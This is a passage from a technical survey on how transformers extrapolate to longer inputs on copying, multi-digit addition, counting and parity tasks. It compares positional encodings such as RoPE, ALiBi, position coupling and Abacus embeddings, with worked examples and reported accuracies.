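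This result shows that a model can do well on long inputs without having learned the intended algorithm. The model extrapolated to 20 times its training length with a rule that is wrong for many strings, and the test did not expose the error because random strings rarely repeat five letters in a row. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) tests repetition directly and finds that copying extrapolates well when every token is unique and poorly when tokens repeat. It attributes the poor extrapolation to the lack of a short program for the general task in RASP-L, a small language for computations that suit transformers.

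### Strings full of repeats

More training on repetitive strings does not solve the problem by itself. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer models on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of them made of long runs of the same letter. The table gives the mean share, over three seeds, of 1,993-letter strings that the models copied perfectly, including stopping in the right place. This length is just inside the training range.

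| Encoding | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.049 |
| RoPE | 0.972 | 0.809 | 0.257 |
| ALiBi | 0.997 | 0.927 | 0.122 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 1.000 | 0.215 | 0.056 |
| Sinusoidal | 0.969 | 0.007 | 0.028 |

Hard-ALiBi was the best encoding for random strings but did much worse than ALiBi and RoPE on long runs. No encoding did well on strings of a single letter, and RoPE's score on these strings varied widely between seeds.

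When every letter in the string is the same, the only difficulty is stopping at the right length, and attention is poorly suited to that. In a string of 300 b's, the first layer has 300 identical value vectors, so their weighted average is the same whatever weights RoPE or ALiBi produces. The length can affect the result only through the share of attention on special tokens such as the start token, and that share shrinks as the string grows.

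Rounding can then erase the signal. In a number format with eight significant binary digits, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding more ones has no effect. Guo and colleagues proved that similar rounding occurs in NoPE and Hard-ALiBi models, and in a version of ALiBi that computes its penalty by repeated addition. Past some number of b's, another b leaves the prediction unchanged, so a model that correctly outputs the last b must output b again and never stops. The proof assumes that the computer adds the attention terms one at a time from left to right with limited precision. It does not cover RoPE, which so far has been shown to fail on these strings only by experiment.

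Wen and colleagues show that the training data affects which rule a model learns. They trained models with standard encodings on binary strings of up to 100 tokens. Models trained on strings in which both symbols were equally likely copied those perfectly but did poorly when one symbol was much more common, which suggests that they relied on matching. Models trained on unbalanced strings copied every kind of string almost perfectly within the training lengths but failed on longer ones. Attention maps of a small RoPE model showed a mixture of the two rules. Some first-layer attention went to the markers around the string, as a position-based rule requires, and some fit local matching. In the final layer, the head attended to the right token but also to nearby wrong ones at regular intervals.

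Two new encodings make a position-based rule easier to learn. Guo and colleagues rotate the value vectors instead of the queries and keys, so a head that attends to the copy marker returns a vector whose angle depends on the distance from the marker. Four heads have rotations that repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions. Dividing a distance of 100 by these periods leaves remainders of 0, 2, 1 and 9, and no other distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 gives the same four. The next layer can therefore find the source token at the corresponding distance from the start token, which amounts to the index rule.

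A two-layer model with this encoding copied all three kinds of string perfectly up to length 2,000. Between lengths 2,008 and 5,000, it averaged 98.0% on random strings and 99.8% on strings of one letter. At length 5,008, accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%. Distances that differ by 5,005 have the same remainders, so a drop near length 5,005 is strong evidence that the model uses the remainders.

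Wen and colleagues' 2D-RoPE instead gives each token a row and a column number, starting a new row after every line break. If the source and the copy are on separate lines, the next token to copy is always one row up at a fixed column offset, however long the string is. One-layer models trained on up to 100 tokens copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times the training length.

2D-RoPE also works in language models. The team pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. On strings four times as long, 2D-RoPE scored 92.0% and RoPE 0%. The two scored similarly on common-sense reasoning, at 46.8 and 45.9 respectively. When another symbol replaced the line break, 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage, but a variant that learns where to start a new row kept it. An encoding can evidently steer a model toward the intended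 algorithm, but 2D-RoPE does so because its designers built in the alignment that copying requires.

### Other algorithms as repeated copying

A transformer that copies reliably could also run other algorithms, because a computation can be done as repeated copying with small edits. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou et al., 2024) takes this idea from the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that works on a tape of symbols. At each step the machine reads one cell, may rewrite it, and moves one cell left or right, so the new tape is a copy of the old one with at most one symbol changed. In a Turing Program, the transformer writes out a series of such tapes before it gives the answer.

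In their format, 57 + 38 becomes:

57+38 | 5h+3i (1,5) | f+d (0,95) | 95

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits in use at each step. The first step adds 7 + 8, giving a result so far of 5 and a carry of 1. The next step drops the used digits, adds 5 + 3 + 1, and extends the result to 95. Most of each line is copied from the line before.

Hou and colleagues trained Hard-ALiBi transformers with about 150 million weights on numbers of up to 50 digits. The models then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy and multiplied them by one-digit and three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy. In another task, the model fitted a line to data by gradient descent, a method that adjusts the estimate a little after each example. After training on problems with up to 50 examples, it was right more than 95% of the time on problems with 80, allowing for small rounding differences.

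These scores require very accurate copying. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes roughly 15,000 tokens of working, so 98% accuracy means fewer than two errors per million tokens, if errors are independent. However, accuracy on longer additions varied considerably across five seeds.

The evidence that the method works for any algorithm is weaker. Hou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of ten randomly generated Turing machines. The models predicted the next tape almost perfectly at two to three times the training length, but the test covered only a single step, and errors could accumulate over a full run. They also proved that a transformer-like program can simulate a Turing machine for a very large number of steps, provided no n-gram repeats. A tape with a long run of zeros breaks that condition, so the method has the same weakness as matching.

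### What pretraining changes

All the models so far learned a narrow task, mostly from scratch. Training on vast amounts of text might help large language models overcome the limits of small ones. To test this, Veitsman and colleagues gave copying and retrieval tasks to four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. In a retrieval task, the model is given a sequence and a query token, and must return the token just before or after where the query appears in the sequence. If the sequence is "k 7 m 4 k 2" and the query is k, the token after the first occurrence is 7 and the token after the last is 2.

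Given a few examples in the prompt and strings of 10 to 50 tokens, the models copied forward almost perfectly, even when tokens repeated. Copying backward was harder, and returning the token before the query was harder than returning the one after it. When the query occurred more than once, the models retrieved poorly in both directions. In theory, forward and backward should be equally hard, and finding the first occurrence should be easier to learn in a general way than copying repeated tokens. Pretraining had therefore strengthened some abilities much more than others.

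The difference between directions comes from the heads the models learned. Returning the preceding token requires an "anti-induction" head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and returns the token before it. Disabling induction heads made forward copying collapse but hardly affected backward copying, while disabling anti-induction heads had the reverse effect. Training on ordinary text probably rewards predicting the next token of a repeated phrase more than predicting the previous one.

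Fine-tuning removed this difference, but some failures remained. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The model was perfect in both directions at copying unique tokens and at retrieving from a query's unique or first occurrence. It made errors when copying repeated tokens or retrieving from a query's last occurrence. Theory predicts the same division for models trained from scratch.

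The large models made related errors when copying longer texts, which were paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomized mock Latin. The errors almost always began at an ambiguous token, one followed by a different token elsewhere in the paragraph. Copying by matching would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weaker if most tokens in such text are ambiguous. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, perhaps because meaning helps determine the next token.

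Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining amplifies some abilities without removing the architecture's limits on length generalization. The fine-tuning evidence comes from one model with absolute encoding, and they acknowledge that a model trained on very long inputs might rarely receive inputs long enough for the limits to matter. Other results suggest that pretraining extends the range of lengths that models can copy. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that SmolLM-360M, a small pretrained model, extrapolates well on copying tasks. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026), pretrained models fine-tuned on random strings of up to 50 tokens stayed near 100% accuracy on short strings but failed abruptly beyond a length that varied by model.

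A steep drop does not prove that the model's rule has stopped working. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that small errors compound. If a model has a 0.1% chance of getting each token wrong, it copies 50 tokens perfectly in 95% of attempts, 1,000 tokens in 37%, and 5,000 tokens in less than 1%.

But compounding alone cannot explain the errors of more recent models. In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on strings of two symbols, 128 to 4,095 tokens long. All five models made mistakes on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer ones. In a second test, they gave three of the models 1,000-symbol strings, each made by repeating a short block and flipping some symbols at random. Accuracy fell as fewer symbols were flipped and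 the strings became more repetitive, even though their length stayed the same.

Guo and colleagues also found that leading models copied random letters almost flawlessly, but not long runs of one letter. When asked to copy 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters in one case and 224 in another, according to *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026). Many of these tests ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, and a model with access to a programming tool could copy text without generating it token by token. But models also make mistakes when copying real documents. Kutomanov also cites a study in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the leading models tested, reproduced passages from contracts exactly only 56% of the time.

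Kutomanov's own experiment, like a Turing Program, combines copying with edits. Seven smaller commercial and open models had to reproduce a text of random words while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. For every model, the odds of losing its place were at least 100 times higher with the densest replacements than with the rarest. This may be because the models find their place by matching the last few words of the copy to the source, and replaced words no longer match. Kutomanov measured only the outputs, so this explanation remains untested.

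## Adding long numbers

Column addition resembles copying, except that the model must find two source digits for each digit it writes. To find them, it needs to track which column it is in. It cannot match what it has just written, the way an induction head does, because the answer is not a copy of either number. Most research on long addition concerns ways to give the model column information.

### Aligning and carrying

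Column addition has two parts. The first is alignment, which pairs units with units, tens with tens and so on. The second is to add each pair together with the carry from the column before. If a and b are the two digits in a column and c is the carry into it, then

answer digit = (a + b + c) mod 10, and carry out = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 10, otherwise 0

Adding two digits and a carry involves only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and short sums already contain all of them. Aligning the digits is harder to extend to longer sums because the location of the matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. For this reason, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) consider alignment the main obstacle in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. When they trained models on sums of up to 10 digits and tested them on 11, the models often used a digit next to the correct one in the addition.

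In 653 + 49 = 702, with every digit and symbol as one token, the 6 is at position 1, the equals sign at position 7 and the answer at positions 8 to 10. The model produces each digit from the position just before it. For the tens digit, that is position 8, and the model needs the 5 at position 2 and the 4 at position 5, which are 6 and 3 places back. The distances are the same for the units digit. In general they are n + s + 1 and s, where n is the number of digits in the second number and s is the number of digits in the sum. For two 100-digit numbers with a 100-digit sum, they are 201 and 100.

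An attention head tuned to one relative distance cannot track distances that grow like this. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* proves this for heads that attend by position alone.

Writing the answer from left to right causes a second problem. The first digit depends on carries from all the later columns, so the model must in effect finish the sum before it writes anything. The sum 653 + 49 starts with 7 only because 3 + 9 produces a carry into the tens, which then produces a carry into the hundreds. A carry can also add a digit to the answer, as in 953 + 49 = 1002, which changes the distances between matching digits.

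Reversing the answer to 207 removes this second problem. The model first writes 2, from 3 + 9 = 12, and each later digit depends only on its own column and one carry. Alignment remains difficult because the model reads the two numbers backward while it writes forward, so the distances to the digits it needs change with each column. They are 4 and 1 for the units and 6 and 3 for the tens, and the hundreds digit is 8 places back. Many researchers also reverse the two inputs, which gives 356 + 94 = 207. This makes the distances 6 and 2 for every column, but they still depend on how long the numbers are.

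Index hints replace the position problem with a matching problem. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* introduced them as marker letters in front of the digits. With zeros added so that the columns match, the sum becomes

a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = d2c0b7a0

After writing c, the model finds the two earlier c's and reads the digits that follow them, 5 and 4. An induction head can do this at any distance. But the markers double the length of the sequence, and the model must write them as well as the digits.

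Position coupling puts the same information into the encoding. Digits in the same column share one position number, wherever they are in the sequence. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, pad the numbers with zeros and reverse only the answer:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
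| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

All three tens digits (5, 4 and 0) have position 7. To write the next digit, the model needs the two input digits whose position is one lower than the last token's, whether the numbers have 3 digits or 200. The starting position, 6 in this example, is random during training, so short sums can train a vector for every position up to a limit fixed in advance.

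### How far models extrapolated

Zhou and colleagues combined index hints and reversed digits with FIRE and randomized positions. They trained six-layer models with 25 million weights on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs answered more than 98% of 100-digit sums exactly. These sums were 2.5 times as long as the longest in training, but earlier attempts had reached at most 1.5 times the training length.

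Every part of this recipe mattered, and the parts interacted. Without index hints, no encoding extrapolated, and NoPE and FIRE did poorly even on 40-digit sums, which were within the training range. With hints, the best runs of the other encodings got visibly worse beyond 60 digits. Randomized positions helped FIRE a great deal but hurt Kerple, a relative encoding whose penalty grows with the logarithm of distance. Random spaces between digits helped Kerple and RoPE slightly but hurt FIRE and NoPE.

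The success also varied between training runs. In ten runs with FIRE, Zhou and colleagues kept the data and its order the same and changed only the initial weights. All ten models had almost no training error and added perfectly within the training range, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely, so it was impossible to predict from short sums which runs could add 100-digit numbers. Another 15 runs combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders. The order also affected accuracy on long sums, although some initial weights did well with almost any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training. Stronger weight decay helped slightly, but a model ten times larger was no more reliable.

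Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90% of the mistakes FIRE models made on 100-digit sums involved a single digit. Errors were about as common with a carry as without one. These models seem to have learned a correct procedure but occasionally made a mistake in applying it. Models with other encodings made systematic errors, losing track of where the numbers began or ended and stopping too soon.

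McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, aimed for a more reliable method, noting that Zhou and colleagues' runs ranged from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90. Their Abacus embeddings give each digit a learned vector for its place within its own number, which is almost the same idea as position coupling, though developed independently. They reverse the inputs as well as the answer and add no padding.

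The researchers trained 16-layer models on sums of up to 20 digits, each for one day on one GPU, and reported the mean of three runs. On longer sums, with both numbers at most 100 digits long, the standard transformer averaged 92.9% accuracy. A looped version, which passes the data repeatedly through the same layers and adds the original input back each time, averaged 99.1%.

The models could still add 120-digit numbers, six times the training length, but the scheme has a limit near that length. In training, the count of places starts at a random number from 1 to 100. A sum of two 20-digit numbers can have 21 digits, so the highest place the model trains on is 120. A wider random range raises the limit but gives the model more vectors to train.

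Cho and colleagues extrapolated further with a much smaller network of one layer and four heads. They trained it on sums of up to 30 digits, and its median accuracy across eight runs was above 95% at 200 digits, the longest they tested in that experiment. The table compares how far the two groups' models extrapolated from each training length.

| Longest training sums | Best run with FIRE and index hints | Median run with position coupling |
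|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 or more |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 or more |

The comparison understates the gap, since a method looks better when judged by its best run than by its median run. Cho and colleagues also trained their own models with index hints, using simpler encodings than FIRE. These models worked up to about 50 digits and failed completely at 70 or more. One likely reason is that a hint and its digit are separate tokens, so the model must first learn to connect them, whereas position coupling puts both into a single vector.

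Coupling can also help RoPE extrapolate. A 12-layer model with ordinary RoPE, trained on sums of up to 40 digits, failed as soon as the sums got longer. Rotating queries and keys according to coupled positions, and varying the rotation speed during training, made the model extrapolate much better, up to 100 digits. RoPE's poor record on addition is therefore at least partly due to the position numbers it receives.

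Position coupling also went further than the Turing Programs described earlier, and without any written steps.

### Addition in one layer

Cho and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer, two heads and coupled positions can add long numbers. In the example above, after the model has written "20", its last token is the 0 at coupled position 7, and it must produce the hundreds digit next.

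The first head attends to the input digits at position 6, which are 6 and 0, and obtains their sum, 6. The second head works out the carry by attending to all three tokens at position 7: the 5 and the 4 from the inputs, and the 0 from the answer. The head needs the answer digit because 5 + 4 = 9 produces a carry only if another carry came in. Adding the two input digits and subtracting the answer digit gives 9 or 10 if the column passed on a carry, and 0 or −1 if it did not. Here 5 + 4 − 0 = 9, so there is a carry, and the feed-forward network outputs 6 + 1 = 7.

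The first head must find the tokens whose position is one lower than the current token's. In the proof, every position has a code of P numbers, each +1 or −1, based on its binary digits. The query contains the code of the current position, and each key contains the code of its own position plus one. If the two codes match, their dot product is P, and otherwise it is at most P − 2. Multiplying the scores by a constant M therefore puts the scores of the matching tokens at least 2M above the rest.

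With M = 5, a wrong token gets at most 0.00005 times the attention weight of a right token. A 200-digit sum has about 600 tokens, so all the wrong tokens together get at most about 3% of the weight of one right token. Attention dilution is therefore easy to control at these lengths.

P numbers can encode 2^P positions, so the maximum length grows exponentially with the size of the embedding. With a d-dimensional embedding, the construction handles numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, which is 1,022 digits for d = 37.

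A one-layer NoPE transformer cannot add in general because it must give the same first output for any two inputs that contain the same tokens in a different order and end in the same token. For example, "653 + 49 =" and "356 + 94 =" contain the same tokens, but the sums are 702 and 450. Cho and colleagues calculated that such a model can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right. Deeper NoPE models avoid this limit because they can recover positions from the causal mask.

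To see whether training produces the two-head construction, the researchers trained a one-layer, two-head model on sums of up to five digits and examined its attention on six-digit sums. The heads had nearly the same roles as in the proof, with one attending to the two input digits of the next column and the other to the three tokens that determine the carry.

Models with one to five layers extrapolated about equally well, while those with six did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper models have more capacity to learn shortcuts that fit the short sums, but they did not test this. Small models needed both zero-padding and reversal to do well, whereas six-layer models performed better than small ones when either was missing.

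### Adding many numbers

When a model adds more than two numbers, each column contains more digits, so the model has to attend to more tokens for each digit of the answer. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in a model with FIRE. When it added eleven numbers, its attention map showed eleven lines, one for each number. Models that had to give the answer directly failed on sums larger than those in training, whichever encoding they used.

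The remedy was to have the model write a running total. For 57 + 48 + 96 it produces

057+048+096=000>750>501>102

The running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201 appear with their digits reversed. Each step adds one number to the previous total, so the model never has to attend to more than a few tokens, however many numbers there are. Every token has two position numbers, one for its column and one for its turn. For example, 048 has the same turn number as 750 (57 reversed), the total the model must add it to.

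The researchers trained models on up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits and tested them on up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. At every size tested, a two-layer, two-head model had a median accuracy of at least 90.0% over six runs. A six-layer, eight-head model had a median of at least 67.8%. The biggest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so if errors are independent, 90% accuracy means only about one error per 10,000 tokens. Models that wrote running totals but used NoPE or FIRE instead of coupling still failed completely at 13 numbers of 13 digits.

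The same approach works for multiplication when each token has three position numbers and the model first writes the product for each digit of the second number, then adds these products. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. Without the written steps, no encoding gave good results even at the training lengths, so aligning digits is not the only difficulty in multiplication.

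### Remainders modulo 100 and 101

A small change in the task can stop models from extrapolating with either absolute or relative encodings. Models trained to add short numbers modulo 100 (giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 100) extrapolate perfectly to longer numbers with both types of encoding, but models trained on addition modulo 101 fail with both. *Relating the Seemingly Unrelated* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to the fact that only the last two digits of each number affect the answer modulo 100, while every digit can affect it modulo 101.

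When numbers are added modulo 100, only their last two digits affect the answer. For example, 11234 + 15678 = 26912 and 34 + 78 = 112 both leave a remainder of 12. The model can ignore the other digits however long the numbers are, so success on long numbers is not evidence that it can align them.

In addition modulo 101, every digit of the inputs affects the answer. For example, 11234 + 15678 = 26912, which leaves a remainder of 46. Dropping the first digit of each input gives 1234 + 5678 = 6912, which leaves 44, and keeping only the last two digits gives 34 + 78 = 112, which leaves 11. A model that had learned from four-digit numbers to ignore any fifth digit would answer 44.

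The remainder of a sum modulo 101 can be found by the same rule at every length. Because 100 is one less than 101, each factor of 100 counts as −1, so one can split the sum into pairs of digits, starting from the right, and alternately add and subtract them. For 26912 this gives 12 − 69 + 2 = −55, which is the same as 46 modulo 101. But the number of terms grows with the input, and a model that answers immediately has to combine them all in a fixed number of layers, even if it knows the column of each digit.

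Xu and colleagues argue from such cases that researchers have focused too much on components like the encoding and too little on the task. Ordinary addition suits relative encodings because shifting both inputs by the same number of places shifts the answer equally, as in 8 + 9 = 17 and 800 + 900 = 1700. In multiplication, shifting both inputs by two places shifts the answer by four, as in 8 × 9 = 72 and 800 × 900 = 720000. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the format matters too. Zhou and colleagues' relative encodings failed at ordinary addition without index hints because, in their format, the distance between matching digits grew with the length of the numbers.

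The range of the training data can matter even for shorter inputs. Xu and colleagues report that models trained on numbers of one length usually handle shorter ones, but fail on those too if all the training numbers begin with a digit above 5.

### Does the encoding supply the algorithm?

Abacus embeddings and position coupling work because their designers used their knowledge of addition to decide which digits belong together. A skeptic could therefore say that the designers solved the hard part of the problem and left the model a table of 200 cases to learn. *Position as Probability* (2025) criticizes alignment markers on similar grounds, calling them hand-crafted supervision and stating that performance collapses once the pattern of markers changes.

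The experiments partly test this objection. They show that the models learn part of the algorithm, including how to use the shared position numbers. Models trained on 10 digits reached only 70, while those trained on 30 reached at least 200. Training length should hardly matter if coupled positions contained the whole algorithm. Index hints supply nearly the same information but work much less well. The one-layer model also had to learn to add digits with one head and detect carries with the other. However, the models do not learn which digits to align, and their success is no evidence that they could.

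Cho and colleagues also used long sums to choose which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to test. For each run, they picked the one with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums in a validation set. Accuracy on long sums can rise and fall during training, so someone who had only short sums might have picked a worse checkpoint.

One reply to the skeptic is that every method of extrapolation has to assume something. Short sums are equally consistent with ordinary addition and with a rule that adds numbers of up to 20 digits and answers 0 for anything longer. *On the Limitations and Capabilities of Position Embeddings for Length Generalization* (Chen, Liang and Lin, 2025) cites a "no free lunch" theorem, under which every learning method does equally well on long inputs when averaged over all the rules that agree on the short ones. RoPE and NoPE also make assumptions, but theirs are less suited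 to addition.

Training data could also supply the assumption, so the theorem does not show that it must be in the encoding. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two options. It used encoder-only models that produce all digits of the answer at once, with every number padded to a fixed length. If that length is 20, matching digits are always 21 places apart, so a model with relative encoding has only one distance to learn. Models trained on numbers of up to 5 digits extrapolated to numbers of nearly 50 digits with relative encoding, but their accuracy dropped sharply at 6 digits with absolute encoding.

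Sabbaghi and colleagues then tried to teach the absolute model about columns by adding the same number of zeros to the end of both inputs in its training data. A sum like 12 + 34 could become 1200 + 3400. The model got more than 99.9% of such shifted sums right but still failed on ordinary longer ones. At 10 digits, most errors were in the units digit, the easiest to compute, because every training number with more than 5 digits had ended in zero and the model had learned a false connection between a number's length and its last digit. They also proved, for a simplified one-layer model, that training with relative encoding generalizes and that adding shifted examples does not achieve the same.

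This is good evidence against one natural kind of extra data, but it doesn't rule out better kinds. One possibility is longer examples of a related task, which *Extrapolation by Association* studies with RoPE. The relative model had also learned a false cue from the padding that always separated the numbers in training, so its accuracy fell abruptly when the numbers filled the whole available length.

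Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute the model's more gradual decline at other lengths to long chains of carries, which are hard to resolve when the model writes all digits at once. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits add to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. Five such columns in a row occur in fewer than one in 1,000 random 50-digit sums. High accuracy on random sums is therefore weak evidence that the model can solve a case like 999…9 + 1.

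The methods also differ in how much the designer must know about the task. Abacus embeddings require only that the model can recognize digits. They improved extrapolation when combined with either FIRE or RoPE. McLeish and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of addition and subtraction, and these extrapolated on both operations. But they did no tests on ordinary language, so the embeddings' effect in a general-purpose model is unknown. Position coupling needs a new numbering for each task, and Cho and colleagues designed separate ones for multiplication, copying and a puzzle on a two-dimensional grid.

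### Learning which positions belong together

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the designer's role by having the model learn the relations between positions. They first asked which tasks an encoding can help with, using a measure they called Sequential Representation Complexity. This is the smallest number of distinct operations needed to compute the answer one token at a time, for all inputs up to a given length. Three operations are enough for column addition at any length: one for the units digit, one for every middle digit, and one for the final carry.

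They conjecture that changing the encoding can produce length generalization only if this number stays constant as the inputs get longer. An encoding can help the model find where to apply an operation it has already learned, but it can't supply a new operation. Addition modulo 101 without written steps seems not to meet this condition, because each extra digit requires an operation with more inputs.

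Chen and colleagues proved that when the number of operations does rise, for almost all functions on strings of 0s and 1s no encoding works, even if the designer knows the function. However, any particular task may be an exception. They proved the positive half of their result only for a simplified model in which attention ignores the content of tokens.

For addition, no relation that depends only on two positions can identify the matching digits at every length unless the numbers are padded to a common length. Their solution, called Scale Hint, gives the encoding the number of digits n as well:

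φ(i, j, n) = K⌊(i − j)/n⌋ + min((i − j) mod n, K − 1)

Here i is the attending position, j is the position it attends to, and K is a constant. The model treats all pairs of positions with the same φ alike. Suppose K = 4 and the inputs and the answer all have reversed digits. The matching digits are then n and 2n + 1 places back, so their distances grow with the length of the numbers, but their φ values stay the same. The distances are 3 and 7 for n = 3, and 100 and 201 for n = 100, and the formula gives 4 and 9 in both cases. The digits of the previous column, which the model needs for the carry, get 5 and 10 at both lengths.

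Models trained on 10,000 sums of up to 5 digits and tested on up to 20 did better with a hand-designed encoding of this kind than with ordinary absolute or relative encodings. Models also trained faster and extrapolated better with Scale Hint than with every number padded to 20 digits. But these designs can be brittle. Chen and colleagues' ideal encoding for copying strings padded to length 10 failed on strings of length 20.

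In the last step, a trainable function replaces the formula for φ. The researchers trained models to pick out the first, middle or last token of strings up to length 10, then tested them on lengths up to 20. Absolute encoding extrapolated only for the first token and relative encoding only for the last, while the learned relation worked for all three. They also trained models with the learned relation on copying, reversing, shifting, parity with written steps, and multiplication and division by a single digit, using lengths up to 5 and testing up to 10. The learned relation extrapolated on several of these tasks, usually better with Scale Hint.

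This answers the skeptic in principle, because the model learns which positions belong together, but only partly in practice. The reported tests of the learned relation do not include adding two long numbers, and the researchers again chose checkpoints by their average accuracy over all lengths, including lengths not seen in training. Chen and colleagues write that knowledge of the task remains essential and that one learned encoding is unlikely to work for everything.

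In *Position as Probability*, the model instead keeps a probability distribution over each token's possible positions and updates it with a trainable rule. General-purpose methods that don't encode which column a digit is in have made less progress on long sums. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* gives the example of adding 50 and 60,187,731,105. The baseline model got the first six digits right and the model with random fractional positions got the first eight, but both filled in the rest with fives.

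## Counting, parity and repeating patterns

Copying and addition require a model to find particular tokens, whereas counting requires an attention head that treats all tokens alike. Some counting tasks extend well to longer inputs, as this uniform treatment might suggest. But accuracy on parity, the task of deciding whether a count is odd or even, stayed near chance with every encoding that Ruoss and colleagues tested.

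### Counting with equal attention

A head that gives every token the same score can measure how common a symbol is. If the value is 1 for each 1 in a string of bits and 0 for each 0, the weighted sum at position t is

share(t) = (number of 1s among the first t tokens) / t

An attention head that weights all tokens equally can help solve majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s. For 10110, each token gets a weight of 0.2, so the head returns 0.6, the fraction of 1s. The feed-forward network compares this with 0.5 and outputs yes. The model needs no positional information, and the same threshold is correct at every length.

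Single-bracket matching asks whether brackets of one kind pair up properly. It takes two such layers and a causal mask. In the first layer, the value is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, so the head returns the number of unclosed brackets divided by the position:

| String | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
|)( | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |

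A string is balanced if these numbers end at 0 and are never negative. Both strings end at 0, but the lower one closes a bracket too early, at position 3. To detect this, the feed-forward network turns negative numbers positive and sets all others to 0, which gives 0, 0, 1/3 and 0. In the next layer, another head with equal attention averages them to 1/12. For a balanced string of any length, this average is exactly 0.

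Both procedures always work with exact arithmetic, but longer inputs require more precision. Zhu and Chiang (2026) trained one-layer models without positional encoding on majority, using odd lengths up to 51, in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*. At length 511, mean accuracy over 20 seeds was 82.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

An imprecise threshold would cause a loss of about this size. At length 51, the closest possible vote is 25 to 26, so any threshold between 0.490 and 0.510 gives perfect answers. At length 511, the threshold must lie between 0.499 and 0.501. A threshold of 0.510 would misjudge about 17% of random strings of that length.

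Zhu and Chiang also calculated the fraction of weight settings, within fixed bounds, that solve majority perfectly at length n. This fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log n). Adding sinusoidal positions, which the task doesn't need, makes it shrink faster, but the trained models did no worse with them, at 87.5%. The fraction is therefore only a rough guide to what training finds.

### Three tasks that sound alike

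Three questions about a string seem to need the same kind of counting: whether its length is even, whether it consists of "ab" repeated, and whether it contains an even number of b's. The last question is parity, with b in place of 1.

| String | Even length | Repeats "ab" | Even number of b's |
|---|---|---|---|
| abab | yes | yes | yes |
| ab | yes | yes | no |
| abba | yes | no | yes |
| abb | no | no | yes |

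A model can tell whether a string's length is even from position alone. To check whether a string is "ab" repeated, it must also compare each symbol with its position, since every a belongs at an odd position and every b at an even one. Parity, which is whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, depends on the symbols and not on their positions.

An encoding that repeats every two positions would help with even length and repeated "ab". Standard RoPE never repeats exactly, so Jerad and colleagues built a version that does. For a period of 2, one pair of dimensions rotates by half a turn per position. A head then compares each position i with the start token at position 0, whose score is

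score(i, 0) = C·cos(πi)

The start token's score is C at even positions and −C at odd ones, while every other token scores 0. If C is large, even positions give all their attention to the start token and odd positions give it none. With a value of 1 for the start token and 0 for the rest, the head outputs 1 at even positions and 0 at odd ones. The rotation produces only two angles, so the gap between the start token's score and the others stays at C for every input length. In the fixed-distance head described earlier, the gap between the highest score and the rest disappears as inputs grow.

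Jerad and colleagues used the same set-up as in their experiments on nearby and distant symbols, training on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500. The table gives the longest perfect length, this time for the best run instead of the average.

| Encoding | Even length | Repeated "ab" |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE with a constructed period | 500 | 500 |
| NoPE | 41 | 96 |
| Sinusoidal with a constructed period | 41 | 44 |
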